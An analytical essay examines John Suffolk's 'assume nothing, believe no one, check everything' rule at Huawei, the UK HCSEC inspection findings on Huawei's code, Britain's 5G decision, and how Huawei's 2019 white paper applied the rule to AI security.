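# John Suffolk's rule "assume nothing, believe no one, check everything" and its application to AI

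## Who John Suffolk is and what his rule says

John Suffolk is a British technology executive who served as the UK government's chief information officer before running cyber security at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. His rule for judging technology, "assume nothing, believe no one, check everything" (the ABC rule), recurs in the white papers Huawei issued under his name. A buyer who follows it relies on test results rather than the seller's reputation or nationality. Huawei first applied the rule to network equipment and software, and in 2019 Suffolk's office extended it to AI systems.

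In government Suffolk was also chief information security officer, and he served three prime ministers, according to the World Economic Forum's short, undated profile, *John Suffolk*. He joined Huawei in 2011 as Global Cyber Security Officer, a title later expanded to include privacy. *Cyber Security Perspectives* (Suffolk, 2013), the second of three white papers with that title, placed the post directly under Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive. The officer drew up the security strategy and supervised how departments carried it out. He also supported the company's government and public relations, so persuading outsiders was part of the job from the start. Huawei had 1,700 customers in 170 countries, according to IT World Canada's *Huawei security and privacy chief calls for government collaboration*.

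Suffolk still held the post in 2019. By 2025 Huawei was giving a similar title to another executive, Sean Yang, which suggests that Suffolk had handed over the post by then. However, the World Economic Forum's profile still lists Suffolk as the current officer.

### A supplier under suspicion

A telephone company that buys network equipment cannot tell from the outside everything the equipment does. It depends on the vendor that sells the equipment, and the vendor depends on its parts suppliers. Suffolk (2012) listed what could go wrong in *Cyber Security Perspectives*. Someone could build in a "kill switch" that shuts the network down, or a function that sends data to another country. Someone could also bribe an engineer, slip a bad component into the supply chain, or add a backdoor, a hidden function that only a person who knows its trigger can activate. An inspector can search for a backdoor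 in the source code, the human-readable text of a program, but only if the vendor gives access to it.

Every vendor faces these questions, but Huawei faced them as a company headquartered in China that several governments had already shut out of contracts. It responded first with denials. Ken Hu, the deputy chairman, wrote in the foreword to the 2013 paper that no government had ever asked the company to alter its products or hand over data. Huawei also said in an undated statement that there was no evidence it had ever endangered a customer's network. Such denials do little to persuade anyone who is already suspicious, since a company that did spy for its government would say the same things.

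Huawei needed assurance, meaning evidence, rather than the supplier's word, that justifies a buyer's or regulator's confidence. According to Coda Story, Suffolk told a committee of British MPs in 2019, "We stand naked in front of the world", and said he wanted outsiders to find faults, whether one or a thousand.

### Where the wording comes from

The rule already appears in the September 2012 paper, at the end of a passage about attackers. Suffolk said that Huawei's staff take each method of attack and ask what someone would need to do to carry it out, then whether a cheaper, less risky method would be more likely to succeed. They plan their defences from the answers. He summarised the company's "current model" as "we assume nothing, we believe no one, and we check everything". At this point the rule described how security engineers think and did not involve buyers.

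The October 2013 paper introduces the three clauses with the words "Our mantra for cyber security has always been", although the paper from a year earlier had presented them as the "current model". Neither paper shows that Huawei used the words before 2012, so the "always" rests on the company's word. It is also unclear who wrote the sentence. In the acknowledgements, Suffolk named some thirty colleagues and wrote that his role was "to edit their fine work" into a statement of Huawei's position. The 2013 paper is therefore good evidence of what Huawei wanted to say in public, but weaker evidence of what Suffolk personally thought.

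The third paper, *Cyber Security Perspectives* (December 2014), consists mainly of a hundred questions for buyers to ask their technology vendors. In a note to one of them, Suffolk (2014) recommended the "ABC model" to both buyers and sellers as "a good adage". People usually use "adage" for a saying already in circulation, and he did not claim to have coined it.

British detectives use a rule similar to Suffolk's. The College of Policing's *The role and obligations of the investigator*, guidance for police in England and Wales, recommends an "ABC approach" to evidence: "Assume nothing, Believe nothing, Challenge everything". A version with "check everything" appears in *TDT and ABC* (2025), a blog post by the training firm FIS International for people who conduct investigative interviews. The post presents the ABC as a way to counter the ordinary tendency to presume that others are honest.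 Both texts are more recent than Huawei's first white paper (the police guidance cites disclosure rules of 2022), so they don't show who borrowed from whom. Suffolk, a former British official, may have taken a common investigators' saying with him to Shenzhen, but that is only a plausible guess.

By 2019 Huawei was using the rule in diplomacy as well as engineering. Bill Bennett's *Huawei cyber security ABC talk* relays a trade reporter's account of a speech in Brussels in which Ken Hu, by then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, spelled out what the letters ABC stand for. Hu added that "both trust and distrust should be based on facts", a point the white papers had only hinted at. He said that facts must be verifiable and that verification must be based on standards.

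### Assume nothing

The first clause is aimed mainly at the assumption that a product's brand, or the country where the brand has its headquarters, shows how safe the product is. According to Huawei's summary of his views, Suffolk called it a myth that everything Western is good and everything Eastern is bad.

He argues this most fully in the 2012 paper, which starts from an American audit. In March 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the global supply chain could put national security at risk. Officials at four departments had told its investigators that they did not know how much "foreign-developed" equipment their telecommunications networks contained. Suffolk objected that nobody seemed to have defined the term. Chinese partners made over a quarter of the products of Huawei's American rival Cisco. Nokia Siemens Networks had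 ten factories, five of them in China. By its own count, Huawei bought 32% of its components from the United States, worth some $6.5 billion in 2011, and only 30% from mainland China. Suffolk concluded that "foreign developed" was meaningless and that a security policy based solely on a provider's nationality was bound to be ineffective.

One of these figures changed as Huawei repeated it. In 2012 the claim was that 70% of components came from suppliers outside mainland China. In 2013 Suffolk and his colleagues, citing the earlier paper, wrote that "up to 70%" of components were not from Huawei. The second measure is broader, since it includes chips from other companies in mainland China. If the 2012 figure is right, the share from other firms must therefore be at least 70%, rather than up to 70%. Despite the error, the modest point that a Huawei box contains the work of many companies still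 holds. Suffolk was still making that point in March 2019, when he told a press conference that the name on a box "does not detail who made the components" (Suffolk (2019), in *John Suffolk's Statement at the Huawei Press Conference on March 7, 2019*).

The argument shows that a company's headquarters address is a poor guide to where its parts come from, but the main worry was control of the vendor. In Computer Weekly's *Huawei cyber security chief John Suffolk*, an interviewer put to Suffolk the American accusation that Huawei was too close to the Chinese government. The vendor decides how the components fit together, writes much of the software that runs on them and sends out the updates. A government with power over the vendor could try to use all of that, even if the equipment contained American chips.

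Suffolk knew this, and his 2012 list of threats includes a company that receives instructions to shut down networks or to spy. Drawing on a Microsoft paper about supply chains, he replied that a vendor has a strong economic reason to refuse, because customers everywhere, including in its home country, would leave if anyone discovered a deliberate backdoor. He added that a state looking for an accomplice would more likely choose a company under less scrutiny than Huawei. The argument is sensible enough, but it depends on how a company would probably behave, and a buyer who assumes nothing is not supposed to rely on that either.

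In 2019, Suffolk told MPs that Britain should do business with any company that operates within the law. Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, answered that China had plenty of law and asked whether its state repressed human rights. Suffolk said he had no view. "You are a moral vacuum," Lewis replied, according to Computer Weekly. Lewis's question was about the state behind the company, so testing the company's routers could not have answered it.

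### Believe no one

In the white papers, the second clause, "believe no one", applies as much to the vendor's own staff as to outsiders, and this is where Huawei put the heaviest demands on itself. Suffolk wrote in 2012 that the company's software developers could not approve the final test results for their own work or authorise its release. He also acknowledged that having a process does not mean that the process is good or that anyone follows it.

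The reasons for the distrust are mostly mundane. Suffolk and his colleagues observed in 2013 that development teams come under pressure to launch products quickly, without the right testing. An engineer with a deadline has a motive to believe that the product is ready, even without any ill intent. The remedy is independent verification, which means testing or review by people who did not build the product and whom its builders cannot overrule. Suffolk told buyers in 2014 that "you should not mark your own homework". Huawei set up laboratories for this purpose, putting the rule's second clause, "believe no one", into practice.

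The clause also covers suppliers. Suffolk attached his "good adage" to a question about software that a vendor takes from another company and builds into its own product. The buyer should check that the vendor has confirmed that every known flaw in that software is fixed before the product ships, and that the vendor keeps checking after launch, because new flaws come to light.

Read literally, "no one" includes Huawei's senior management, so the rule also applies to Ken Hu's foreword. Suffolk and his colleagues partly accept this in the white papers. In 2013 they declined to vouch for the robustness of their own approach and left that judgement to customers.

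### Check everything

Nobody can check everything, because complex products contain millions of lines of code. The 2013 paper acknowledges that no responsible company can guarantee complete security and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. "Check everything" makes more sense as an instruction to examine every supplier, however reputable, and every stage of a product's life, from design through manufacture to the latest update. How closely to examine each stage depends on the risk. Suffolk allowed for this in 2014 when he suggested that buyers might choose their evaluation methods according to the project's risk and the contract's size.

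A check also needs something to check against, and Huawei had long complained that security standards were inconsistent. One chapter of the 2013 paper is titled "The problem with standards is that they are not standard". Standards overlapped and varied by region and industry, and people used the same terms to mean different things. Two laboratories could test the same product against different requirements and both call it secure. Suffolk and his colleagues quoted John Donaldson, who chaired the international standards committee on conformity assessment (testing whether a product meets a standard), as saying that such testing is pointless without standards.

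For the 2014 paper, Huawei's staff scanned more than 1,200 standards, articles and guides. Suffolk reported that most of this material was about organisations that use technology, and very little was about the companies that make it. He asked the standards bodies to remove duplication and, where possible, to measure outcomes rather than inputs or tasks. He also asked them to build their standards from common blocks, so that a requirement on governance, for instance, would read the same wherever it appears.

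The last request matters most for the rule because only outcomes, such as how many known flaws remain in the product a vendor ships, bear directly on whether the product is safe. A vendor can meet a long list of input requirements, such as training its programmers, and still deliver bad software. Several of the first questions in Huawei's own list of a hundred are also about inputs, such as whether the vendor has a formal strategy, a suitable governance structure or a dedicated board committee. A buyer can confirm all of these without learning anything about the code.

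### Whom the rule suits

If buyers must judge every vendor by the same tests, they cannot reject one for being Chinese. Fierce Network's *A between the lines reading of Huawei's security paper*, a trade column on the 2013 paper, noted that some readers might see the emphasis on security as a marketing ploy to offset revenue lost to national bans. Huawei did little to hide its commercial interest. In 2012 Suffolk wondered in print whether suspicion of foreign products was more than "trade protectionism masquerading as national security", and Huawei repeatedly asks in its papers for fair and non-discriminatory inspections.

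Andy Purdy made the same case after the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers reached American government networks by hiding malicious code in updates from a Texas software firm. The photo caption in Purdy (2021), *After SolarWinds, the U.S. can trust no one*, read "SolarWinds was a trusted vendor until it wasn't". Purdy had once been a senior American cyber security official, but Huawei now paid him, as SecurityWeek noted, and Suffolk had thanked him by name for his contribution to the 2013 and 2014 papers. Although Huawei had a commercial interest in the argument, the example is a good one. A buyer who trusted SolarWinds because it was American and well regarded made exactly the mistake that "assume nothing" forbids.

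The interest shows more clearly when the evidence is inconclusive. Hu's Brussels formula requires facts for both trust and distrust, so a government that cannot point to a backdoor would have no grounds to exclude the vendor. But a well-hidden backdoor leaves no facts to point to. An official who believes no one may reasonably put the burden on the vendor instead, and keep the equipment out until the checks are good enough to justify letting it in. Suffolk's three clauses fit that stricter policy at least as well as they fit Hu's. Which policy a buyer should adopt depends on how much the checks can find.

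## How the checks work and what they found at Huawei

Huawei has its products tested in several laboratories, first its own and later some it does not control. The laboratories use different tools and methods, so one may catch what another has missed. *Making cyber security a part of a company's DNA* (Suffolk, 2013) describes this system in a chapter whose title is the ABC rule.

### Who tests, and who sees the results

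Testing starts while engineers are still writing the software. Automated tools scan the code for errors, and each error goes back to the engineer responsible for that code. Huawei's Internal Cyber Security Lab then checks the product for known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and against the company's minimum security requirements. The lab is separate from the development teams, but its staff work for Huawei. Suffolk and his colleagues call this stage "self-verification".

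The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), in Banbury, Oxfordshire, checks Huawei's products for British networks. Its analysts scan the source code for weaknesses, attack the running software as a hacker would, and review the design. A board that includes British officials supervises the centre. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the analysts send their findings at the same time to Huawei's headquarters, the affected telephone companies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. If a flaw is serious enough to matter nationally, the analysts can withhold the details from Huawei until British networks have protected themselves, as they did in 2019.

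Customers can also do their own testing. Huawei's internal lab has private areas where several customers or their advisers can work at once, using the lab's tools and equipment. A customer who wants more independence from Huawei can hire an outside laboratory whose methods the company does not know.

Some buyers also ask for a certificate under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes down what the product does to protect itself and its data. A licensed laboratory checks those claims at one of seven levels of thoroughness, and a national body issues the certificate. From the fourth level up, the vendor must also make source code available. The certificate covers a particular version of the product and the claims its vendor chose to make, so the evaluation can easily miss a flaw outside those claims. Huawei held certificates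 for several products by 2013.

After an outside evaluation, the customer, the relevant government bodies and Huawei's developers receive a confidential report. It lists the flaws, how serious they are, and what the customer can do until a permanent fix is ready. The developers then correct the flaws in later releases, which customers and governments can test again. Suffolk and his colleagues called this a "closed loop" because what one laboratory learns about one product should change how Huawei builds all its products.

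### Questions about independence

If a vendor employs the testers in a laboratory, the laboratory may be independent in name only. In *100 requirements when considering end-to-end cyber security with your technology vendors*, Suffolk (2014) gave buyers eleven questions on this subject, numbered 50 to 60. The most important is whether the development or marketing departments can ignore what the laboratory finds. Suffolk says the testers should have "a right of veto" over a release. His chapter on verification, published a year earlier, did not mention a veto.

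The buyer should also ask whether headquarters can see and change a report before the customer gets it. Suffolk allowed edits only to avoid accidentally revealing a vulnerability. The buyer should also ask whether the developers can access the laboratory's tools and scripts, since engineers who know the test in advance can make a bad product pass. The laboratory should retest the software after a repair to confirm that the flaw is gone and that "nothing else has been added". The remaining questions are whether outsiders may run their own tests and whether the vendor learns from the results.

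All of this depends on the vendor's answers. Suffolk warned that asking questions is easy, but that a buyer needs skill to judge whether the answers are accurate and auditable.

### A library inside a router

Questions 37 to 45 would apply, for example, to a vendor that builds a router using an open-source encryption library, code that anyone may copy, instead of writing its own encryption software. Before using the library, the vendor should confirm that the download is genuine, because some websites offer copies with malicious code added. It should also check that the library has no known unrepaired flaws and that somebody still maintains it. Automated tools should scan the finished code, and people outside the project should approve the release.

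Two years later a researcher discovers a serious flaw in the library. The vendor now has to find every copy of the library in every product, and engineers may have copied it into the same product more than once. If the vendor misses a copy, any router containing that copy stays open to attack even though the vendor has announced a repair. Suffolk suggested that buyers ask themselves how long they would give a vendor to find such a problem: "A day, a week, a month?"

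In 2013, Suffolk and his colleagues wrote that Huawei kept all its third-party software in one central store and that developers needed approval to take anything from it. They said this let Huawei trace each component to the products that used it.

In June 2018 NCSC officials checked that answer during a visit to Shanghai. They chose OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and had Huawei's engineers search the live development database for it. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* found that Huawei allowed its products to use an "unmanageable" number of versions, some of them with known vulnerabilities. HCSEC then examined the software of a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. One release contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six full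 copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code affected by ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

### The inspectors in Banbury

HCSEC was the hardest test of the ABC rule, because its inspectors had the source code, years to study it and government support. The centre, which Huawei owns and pays for, opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government. At the end of 2018 it had 38 staff, who needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they received their clearance, usually after about six months.

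The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, checks that this arrangement can be trusted. The head of the NCSC chairs it, a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and other members come from government departments and telephone companies. If the members disagree, GCHQ decides. GCHQ also leads the appointment of HCSEC's senior staff, and the government pays for a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

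The auditors, Ernst & Young, repeatedly found no major concerns, although the separation was not perfect. In 2019 three reports reached Huawei before the NCSC or the telephone companies, which is close to what Suffolk meant to rule out with his question about headquarters. All three concerned low-impact flaws, and HCSEC changed its system to prevent a repeat. Huawei was also late with some of the equipment the inspectors requested. Neither lapse suggests that headquarters was steering the results, which were unfavorable to Huawei.

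In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board was still satisfied that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2018, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the Board gave "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks over the long term, a phrase it repeated in the next two reports. But it added that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

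In 2018 HCSEC completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were elementary, such as default passwords. The inspectors also counted the calls in the 4G base station's software to unsafe functions for copying data in memory, which can let an attacker take over a machine. Huawei's own coding rules required safe versions, but for one family of functions the software called the safe versions over 5,000 times and the unsafe ones over 600 times. In places, programmers had made the safe function's name run the unsafe function, so anyone reading the code would think it was safe. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

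The number of reported flaws rose again in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better inspection and a few very poor components, and did not think the products were getting worse. The most serious flaws were in equipment for fixed broadband lines. Huawei repaired them on time, but the repair added a command that could switch off the product's other layers of protection. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this "a complete lack of security awareness". A buyer who skipped the second test that Suffolk recommended would have installed the new problem with the repair.

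According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei had repaired all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported during 2020. Huawei and the telephone companies had also made progress with an ageing operating system, in which one flaw could expose everything running alongside it. About a quarter of the affected circuit boards still needed work. But HCSEC kept finding more faults, and the Board saw "no overall improvement" during the year towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

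### Is it the same software?

HCSEC read Huawei's source code in Banbury, but the routers in the network run binaries, the long strings of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If Huawei had built the installed binaries from different source code, HCSEC could have read every line it had without learning what the routers were running.

To solve this, the inspectors compile the source code themselves and compare their binary with the one Huawei supplies to customers. The two may differ in harmless ways, such as a date inserted during the build, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. The Board calls a successful match "binary equivalence".

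HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply the full code, and it appears to have done so from 2017. The inspectors then matched one broadband product, but no British telephone company could use that version because it depended on other software they did not have.

Trials with more products showed why the work was so slow. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of its tools were out of date, and others could produce different output from the same input. In the Board's 2019 report, the NCSC said it had only limited confidence in Huawei's ability to understand what went into any given build. That doubt is serious because an inspector can hardly confirm what a product contains if its maker is unsure.

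By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight product builds, and Huawei had promised to make matching possible for every official release sold to British telephone companies from December 2020. This was progress, but the HCSEC Oversight Board complained that each match was still a special project, when it should have been a by-product of normal engineering. A match proves only that the inspectors read the right code, which may still be of poor quality and have many security flaws.

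### Suffolk's answers and the $2 billion

Suffolk gave evidence to MPs in June 2019, three months after the Board's harshest report. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) records that he accepted the criticism and blamed much of the problem on the age of the code. He said some customers in poorer countries keep their equipment for 10 or 15 years, so Huawei had kept supporting old versions of its code for them, which led to "clutter". Clearing it up too quickly, he said, could bring networks down. This plausibly explains why Huawei had many versions of a library, but not why a new release contained flaws that had been public for over a decade.

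Norman Lamb, who chaired the committee, asked whether Huawei had failed to communicate its progress or had made too little. "I think it is both," Suffolk replied. He said the first products had already gone through the upgrade and were with HCSEC for evaluation, and that upgrading the whole British range would take three to five years.

The money for this was to come from a wider programme. Huawei's board had resolved in November 2018 to overhaul the company's software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion, and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* mentions a "high-level plan". In 2019 the Oversight Board described the sum as a proposed budget for activities not yet specified, and recalled that similar promises, beginning with Huawei's 2012 white paper, had brought no visible improvement. A year later the NCSC still had not seen a credible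 plan for the overhaul or a reasonable breakdown of the spending. The Oversight Board also compared passages from the 2013 white paper, including the claim about the central store of outside software, with the inspectors' findings. Huawei had written good rules that its engineers did not consistently follow.

### What inspection cannot settle

Even a perfect inspection would cover only the product the inspectors examined. The main objection to relying on the ABC rule is that the Chinese state might later compel Huawei to act against its customers, and that the next update might contain something the inspected version did not.

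Vicky Ford, a Conservative MP, put the second point to Suffolk. He answered that all software has flaws, so an attacker would have little reason to plant one, and compared such an attacker to a burglar who picks a guarded house when the one next door is empty. He added that Huawei limits what any one engineer can change, and that telephone companies decide when to install updates. But a company can decide when to install an update without knowing what is in it. The NCSC's target was for HCSEC to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, and Huawei's updates often changed a large part of the product, so much of it could change between evaluations.

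Julian Lewis asked Suffolk about the Chinese state, quoting a 2017 law that lets its intelligence agencies request help from organisations and citizens. Suffolk said that Huawei had taken legal advice, reviewed by the London firm Clifford Chance, and that the law did not oblige the company to weaken its security. He conceded that no court had tested this reading. He had also said that Huawei would close the business rather than give in to improper pressure from any country, a promise that laboratory testing cannot verify.

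Andrew Martin, a professor of systems security at Oxford, told the same committee that a competent designer would make a backdoor look like a mistake, and HCSEC had found hundreds of mistakes. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Its judgement is valuable because an intelligence agency may know things from other sources, but if Martin is right, the code alone could not have proved it. A hostile state might not need a backdoor anyway, because the NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the ordinary flaws.

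Suffolk and his colleagues reply that buyers should distrust every supplier and test them all alike. In 2014 Suffolk argued that this would also improve the products, because vendors are more likely to invest in security when buyers ask them all the same demanding questions. Alf Zugenmaier, a German professor who gave evidence before Suffolk did, similarly argued that a hidden password does as much harm in an American product as in one from elsewhere.

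This reply is convincing for ordinary flaws. HCSEC inspected only Huawei, so its reports cannot show whether Huawei's code was worse than that of its rivals Ericsson and Nokia. The reply is weaker for state pressure, because if two products pass the same tests and one maker is more exposed to a government that might misuse it, the buyer still has a reason to prefer the other.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

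In January 2020 the British government advised telephone companies on how to limit their use of high-risk vendors, and made HCSEC's continued work one of the conditions for using Huawei. But in July it barred the companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December, as IT World Canada reported, and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

The government cited a change in American sanctions that May as its reason and did not say that anyone had found a backdoor. The change restricted foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around other parts. HCSEC had already begun to examine modified products and expected to need much more work on hardware to reach the same confidence in them. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the NCSC concluded that it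 and HCSEC might no longer be able to provide enough assurance for some products.

Britain's stated reason for excluding the equipment was that it doubted it could check it. That is closer to the strict reading of Suffolk's rule than to Ken Hu's demand for facts to justify distrust. The government also introduced a bill to raise security requirements for every vendor's equipment, with separate powers over particular vendors, so it accepted Suffolk's case for common standards but not that they were enough. HCSEC stayed open because Huawei's older equipment was still running in British networks.

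## How the rule was applied to AI

Suffolk's office applied the ABC rule to AI in a white paper that Huawei released on 19 September 2019. Suffolk himself said little in public about AI. His fullest remarks are in an undated interview, GovInsider's *Huawei's Cybersecurity Chief calls for more focus on AI security*, in which he does not mention the rule. He probably gave the interview in autumn 2019, because the article links to the white paper and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore International Cyber Week 2019 Overview and Key Highlights* (2019) lists him as a keynote speaker at GovWare, a conference held in Singapore from 1 to 3 October.

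### What Suffolk said

Suffolk told GovInsider that AI covers everything from "autonomous killing robots" to very simple tools, and that Huawei did not see it as a separate product. His examples were all features of products Huawei already sold. A chip in its phones recognised objects in photographs. AI had cut the time to set up a stable 5G network from months to a couple of weeks, and it monitored networks for unusual behaviour that might indicate a fault or an attack. It also tracked traffic through network equipment and cut the power when traffic was low, which he said could save up to 20% of the electricity bill.

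If AI is a feature of a router or a base station, the company's existing checks on that equipment should cover it. Suffolk didn't say this explicitly, but his office took much the same view in the white paper.

Suffolk's main worry was complexity, which he called "the mother of evil". He advised officials to look at their suppliers, infrastructure and connected software as a whole, find where the risk was greatest, and keep up with basic work such as installing security updates. He was talking about technology in general, but in the same interview he offered AI as a remedy for the complexity of 5G. He did not address the fact that a network that configures itself has one more complicated part to check.

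GovInsider also reports that Huawei wanted policy makers to regulate AI without delay, and that Suffolk thought Singapore could start the discussion. In an IT World Canada interview that doesn't mention AI, he similarly said that governments would eventually have to legislate on security. He suggested following the GDPR, the European data protection law, which sets a detailed framework but leaves companies room for judgement.

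### The white paper of September 2019

Huawei's *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection* (2019) names no individual author, but its cover credits the GSPO Office, which Suffolk headed, and Shield Lab, part of Huawei's research laboratories. Sean Yang, then the office's director, presented the paper in Shanghai, according to a Huawei press release (2019). The paper is therefore a statement by Suffolk's office, and there is no evidence of how much of it he wrote.

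The office began with cases in which AI had gone wrong or could go wrong. Attackers could add a small amount of malicious data to cause serious errors in the drug doses a model recommended for nearly half of patients. Doctors agreed with only about half the results of cancer-screening software, even though it might be highly accurate, because they saw no reasoning behind the results. A credit-scoring system gave poor scores to immigrants who were not proficient in English.

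In response, the office set seven objectives. "System security and controllability" means that a system works reliably under attack and that its maker can provide evidence of its security. "Transparency and traceability" calls for records of what the system did and explanations of its results. "Privacy protection" means complying with data protection law, and "fairness" includes a way for people to challenge a decision. "Data management" concerns the accuracy and integrity of the data. "Competence" means that the people who build and run the system have the necessary skills, and "deployment objective assurance" requires those people to use the system lawfully and for its stated purpose.

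Any technology company might endorse most of these aims. The paper is more specific about HiAI, Huawei's platform for AI functions on phones and other devices. Both the GSPO and the chief legal officer had to approve HiAI before Huawei could deploy it. Suffolk could therefore hold back an AI product. However, the office presented the double approval as a privacy measure for high-risk businesses, and both officers worked for Huawei.

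The office also reported that more than 3,400 suppliers had signed cyber security agreements with Huawei, and more than 1,300 had signed agreements on data processing. These figures cover Huawei's suppliers in general and don't count AI separately. A signed agreement gives Huawei a legal claim against a careless supplier, but it is still only a promise, so a company following Suffolk's rule would also have to test the parts.

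### Three checks under the old heading

Section 4.5 of the paper, on verification, uses the ABC rule as its heading. The office wrote there that Huawei regularly inspects its AI systems, and listed three kinds of checks in about half a page.

The first is to monitor all activity involving data. Huawei logs each operation throughout the data's life and sends the logs to a central monitoring platform. If a model starts to give strange results, Huawei's engineers can use the logs to trace where the data came from and who changed it, but not to determine whether the data was good in the first place.

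For the second check, Huawei collects feedback from users, including their security and privacy concerns and whether they trust the system's decisions, and then adjusts the system. Users are well placed to notice that a tool fails in practice or treats some people unfairly, but they are unlikely to notice a data leak or a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Most of their feedback also arrives after the product is in use.

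The third comes closest to assurance. Huawei is to "validate multiple system associations" or provide "valid and appropriate evidence" that the system's results can be explained and traced. The office did not define either phrase or say who should receive the evidence and who decides whether it is appropriate.

About a week later, GovInsider published *Can Singapore build secure and fair AI?*, an article written in Huawei's voice that repeated the three checks and advertised Suffolk's conference talk. In all three checks, Huawei itself does the reviewing, adjusting and monitoring.

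In 2014, Suffolk had asked much more demanding questions about a laboratory's independence, its veto and outside access. The AI section covers none of these. The double approval of HiAI resembles a veto, but executives held that power, and the paper does not link their decision to a test result.

The omission is surprising because Suffolk had dealt with outside inspection both in government and later at Huawei. According to GovInsider, while in government he brought together GCHQ, the Cabinet Office and the trade department to discuss how to deal with new vendors, and those talks led to HCSEC in Banbury.

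A charitable explanation is that Huawei's independent laboratory would test a product with AI in it like any other product, and section 4.5 lists only the extra checks. This fits the office's argument in the same paper for building the requirements for AI risks into existing processes instead of creating new ones. Portillo's *Security Assurance and Transparency* (2020), a Huawei presentation from the following year, lends the explanation some support. Portillo placed the ABC rule beside both verification and audit, and described the laboratory with the words "Huawei checks itself and allows others to do the same". But he mentioned AI only among the new technologies that bring new challenges, and did not say what the laboratory would do with an AI model.

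A later chapter of the white paper does recommend that application developers test a model's accuracy and how often it misses what it is supposed to detect. It also recommends that they filter out malicious training data and retrain the model on inputs designed to fool it. These steps are useful, but the chapter leaves them to the developers, who would be marking their own homework, as Suffolk put it in 2014.

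### A base station that cuts its own power

The same chapter sorts AI applications into five levels of capability, from analysing data to acting without a person. Each level adds safeguards to those of the levels below it.

Suffolk's power-saving software shows how this would work. The office listed "intelligent energy saving for base stations" among Huawei's products but did not assign it a level. If the software only advised an engineer to reduce the power, it would be an assisted decision, the fourth level. Suffolk's description suggests that the software acts on its own, which would put it on the fifth level. This classification and the applications in the last column below are inferences.

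| Level of capability | Safeguards added | Possible use in the base station |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Controlled data sharing | Hide individual subscribers in the traffic records and filter out false data |
| Description or diagnosis | Protection of the model | Resist fake traffic patterns designed to fool the model, and prevent its theft |
| Prediction | Explainable results | Show which readings led the model to forecast low traffic |
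| Assisted decision | Traceability | Record which data and which version of the model lay behind each power cut |
| Automated decision or action | Safe adaptation to changing conditions | Keep learning within set limits, and return to fixed rules when the model is unsure |

The paper's most concrete safeguard is to let conventional software with fixed rules make the decision when the system's certainty falls below a threshold. Suppose a telephone company sets the threshold at 90%, and its fixed rule is to keep the station at full power until midnight. At 3 a.m. the model is 97% certain that traffic will stay low, so it switches off part of the station. At 11 p.m. on the night of a concert, the crowd produces a traffic pattern that is rare in the model's data, and the model's certainty drops to 60%. The fixed rule then applies, and the station stays at full power. The company pays for some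 extra electricity, but thousands of people can still make calls.

This works only if the model reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A model can report 97% confidence in a wrong answer, especially if an attacker has designed the input to mislead it, and then the fixed rule never takes over. The company would be relying on the model's assessment of itself, which is hard to reconcile with "believe no one". As a partial remedy, the office suggested training several models and checking whether they agree. Disagreement between models is a better warning than one model's confidence in its own answer, but models trained on the same bad data may all make the same mistake.

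Ranking AI by how much it decides for itself is also questionable. Suffolk had told IT World Canada that "you can't put $10 worth of security into $1 device" and that the vital devices should get the expensive protection. His example was a hospital's wireless insulin pumps, which he called "mini critical infrastructure". By that standard, software that reads cancer scans needs closer checking than software that saves electricity, but on the office's scale it might rank lower. If it counts as "diagnosis", it sits on the second level, where explainable results are not yet required, even though the office had noted that doctors distrusted such software because it gave no reasons for its results. Transparency is one of the seven general objectives, so the office may not have intended to allow unexplained diagnoses, but the scale permits them.

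### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the base station powers down at the wrong moment and an emergency call fails. The white paper contains a "shared responsibility model" that divides the work of preventing this among several parties:

- Data collectors obtain people's permission and look after the quality of the data.
- Solution providers such as Huawei are responsible for the security of the chips, the software framework and any ready-made models.
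- Application developers choose and adapt the models for a particular use, and keep them up to date.
- Deployers, the organisations that put the system to work, make sure that it serves its purpose and control the risks while it runs.
- Customers follow the instructions.

Lawmakers write the rules for all of them, and everyone shares responsibility for privacy, data management and competence.

One company can hold several of these roles. In the example, Huawei could be both the solution provider and the application developer, while the telephone company collects the traffic data and deploys the system. The failed call might be due to bad data, a weak model or a threshold that the telephone company set too low.

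The office's reason for the model is sound. An AI product combines parts from many companies, defects in one part can worsen defects in another, and a customer can rarely tell which part failed. But the same facts make it easy for each company to blame another. Andrew Martin, the Oxford professor who appeared before MPs in June 2019, put the duty more simply in the UK Parliament transcript, saying that each vendor is "ultimately responsible for the products that they sell" and should be checking its own supply chain. The office's list also does not include an independent tester, the same gap described in section 4.5.

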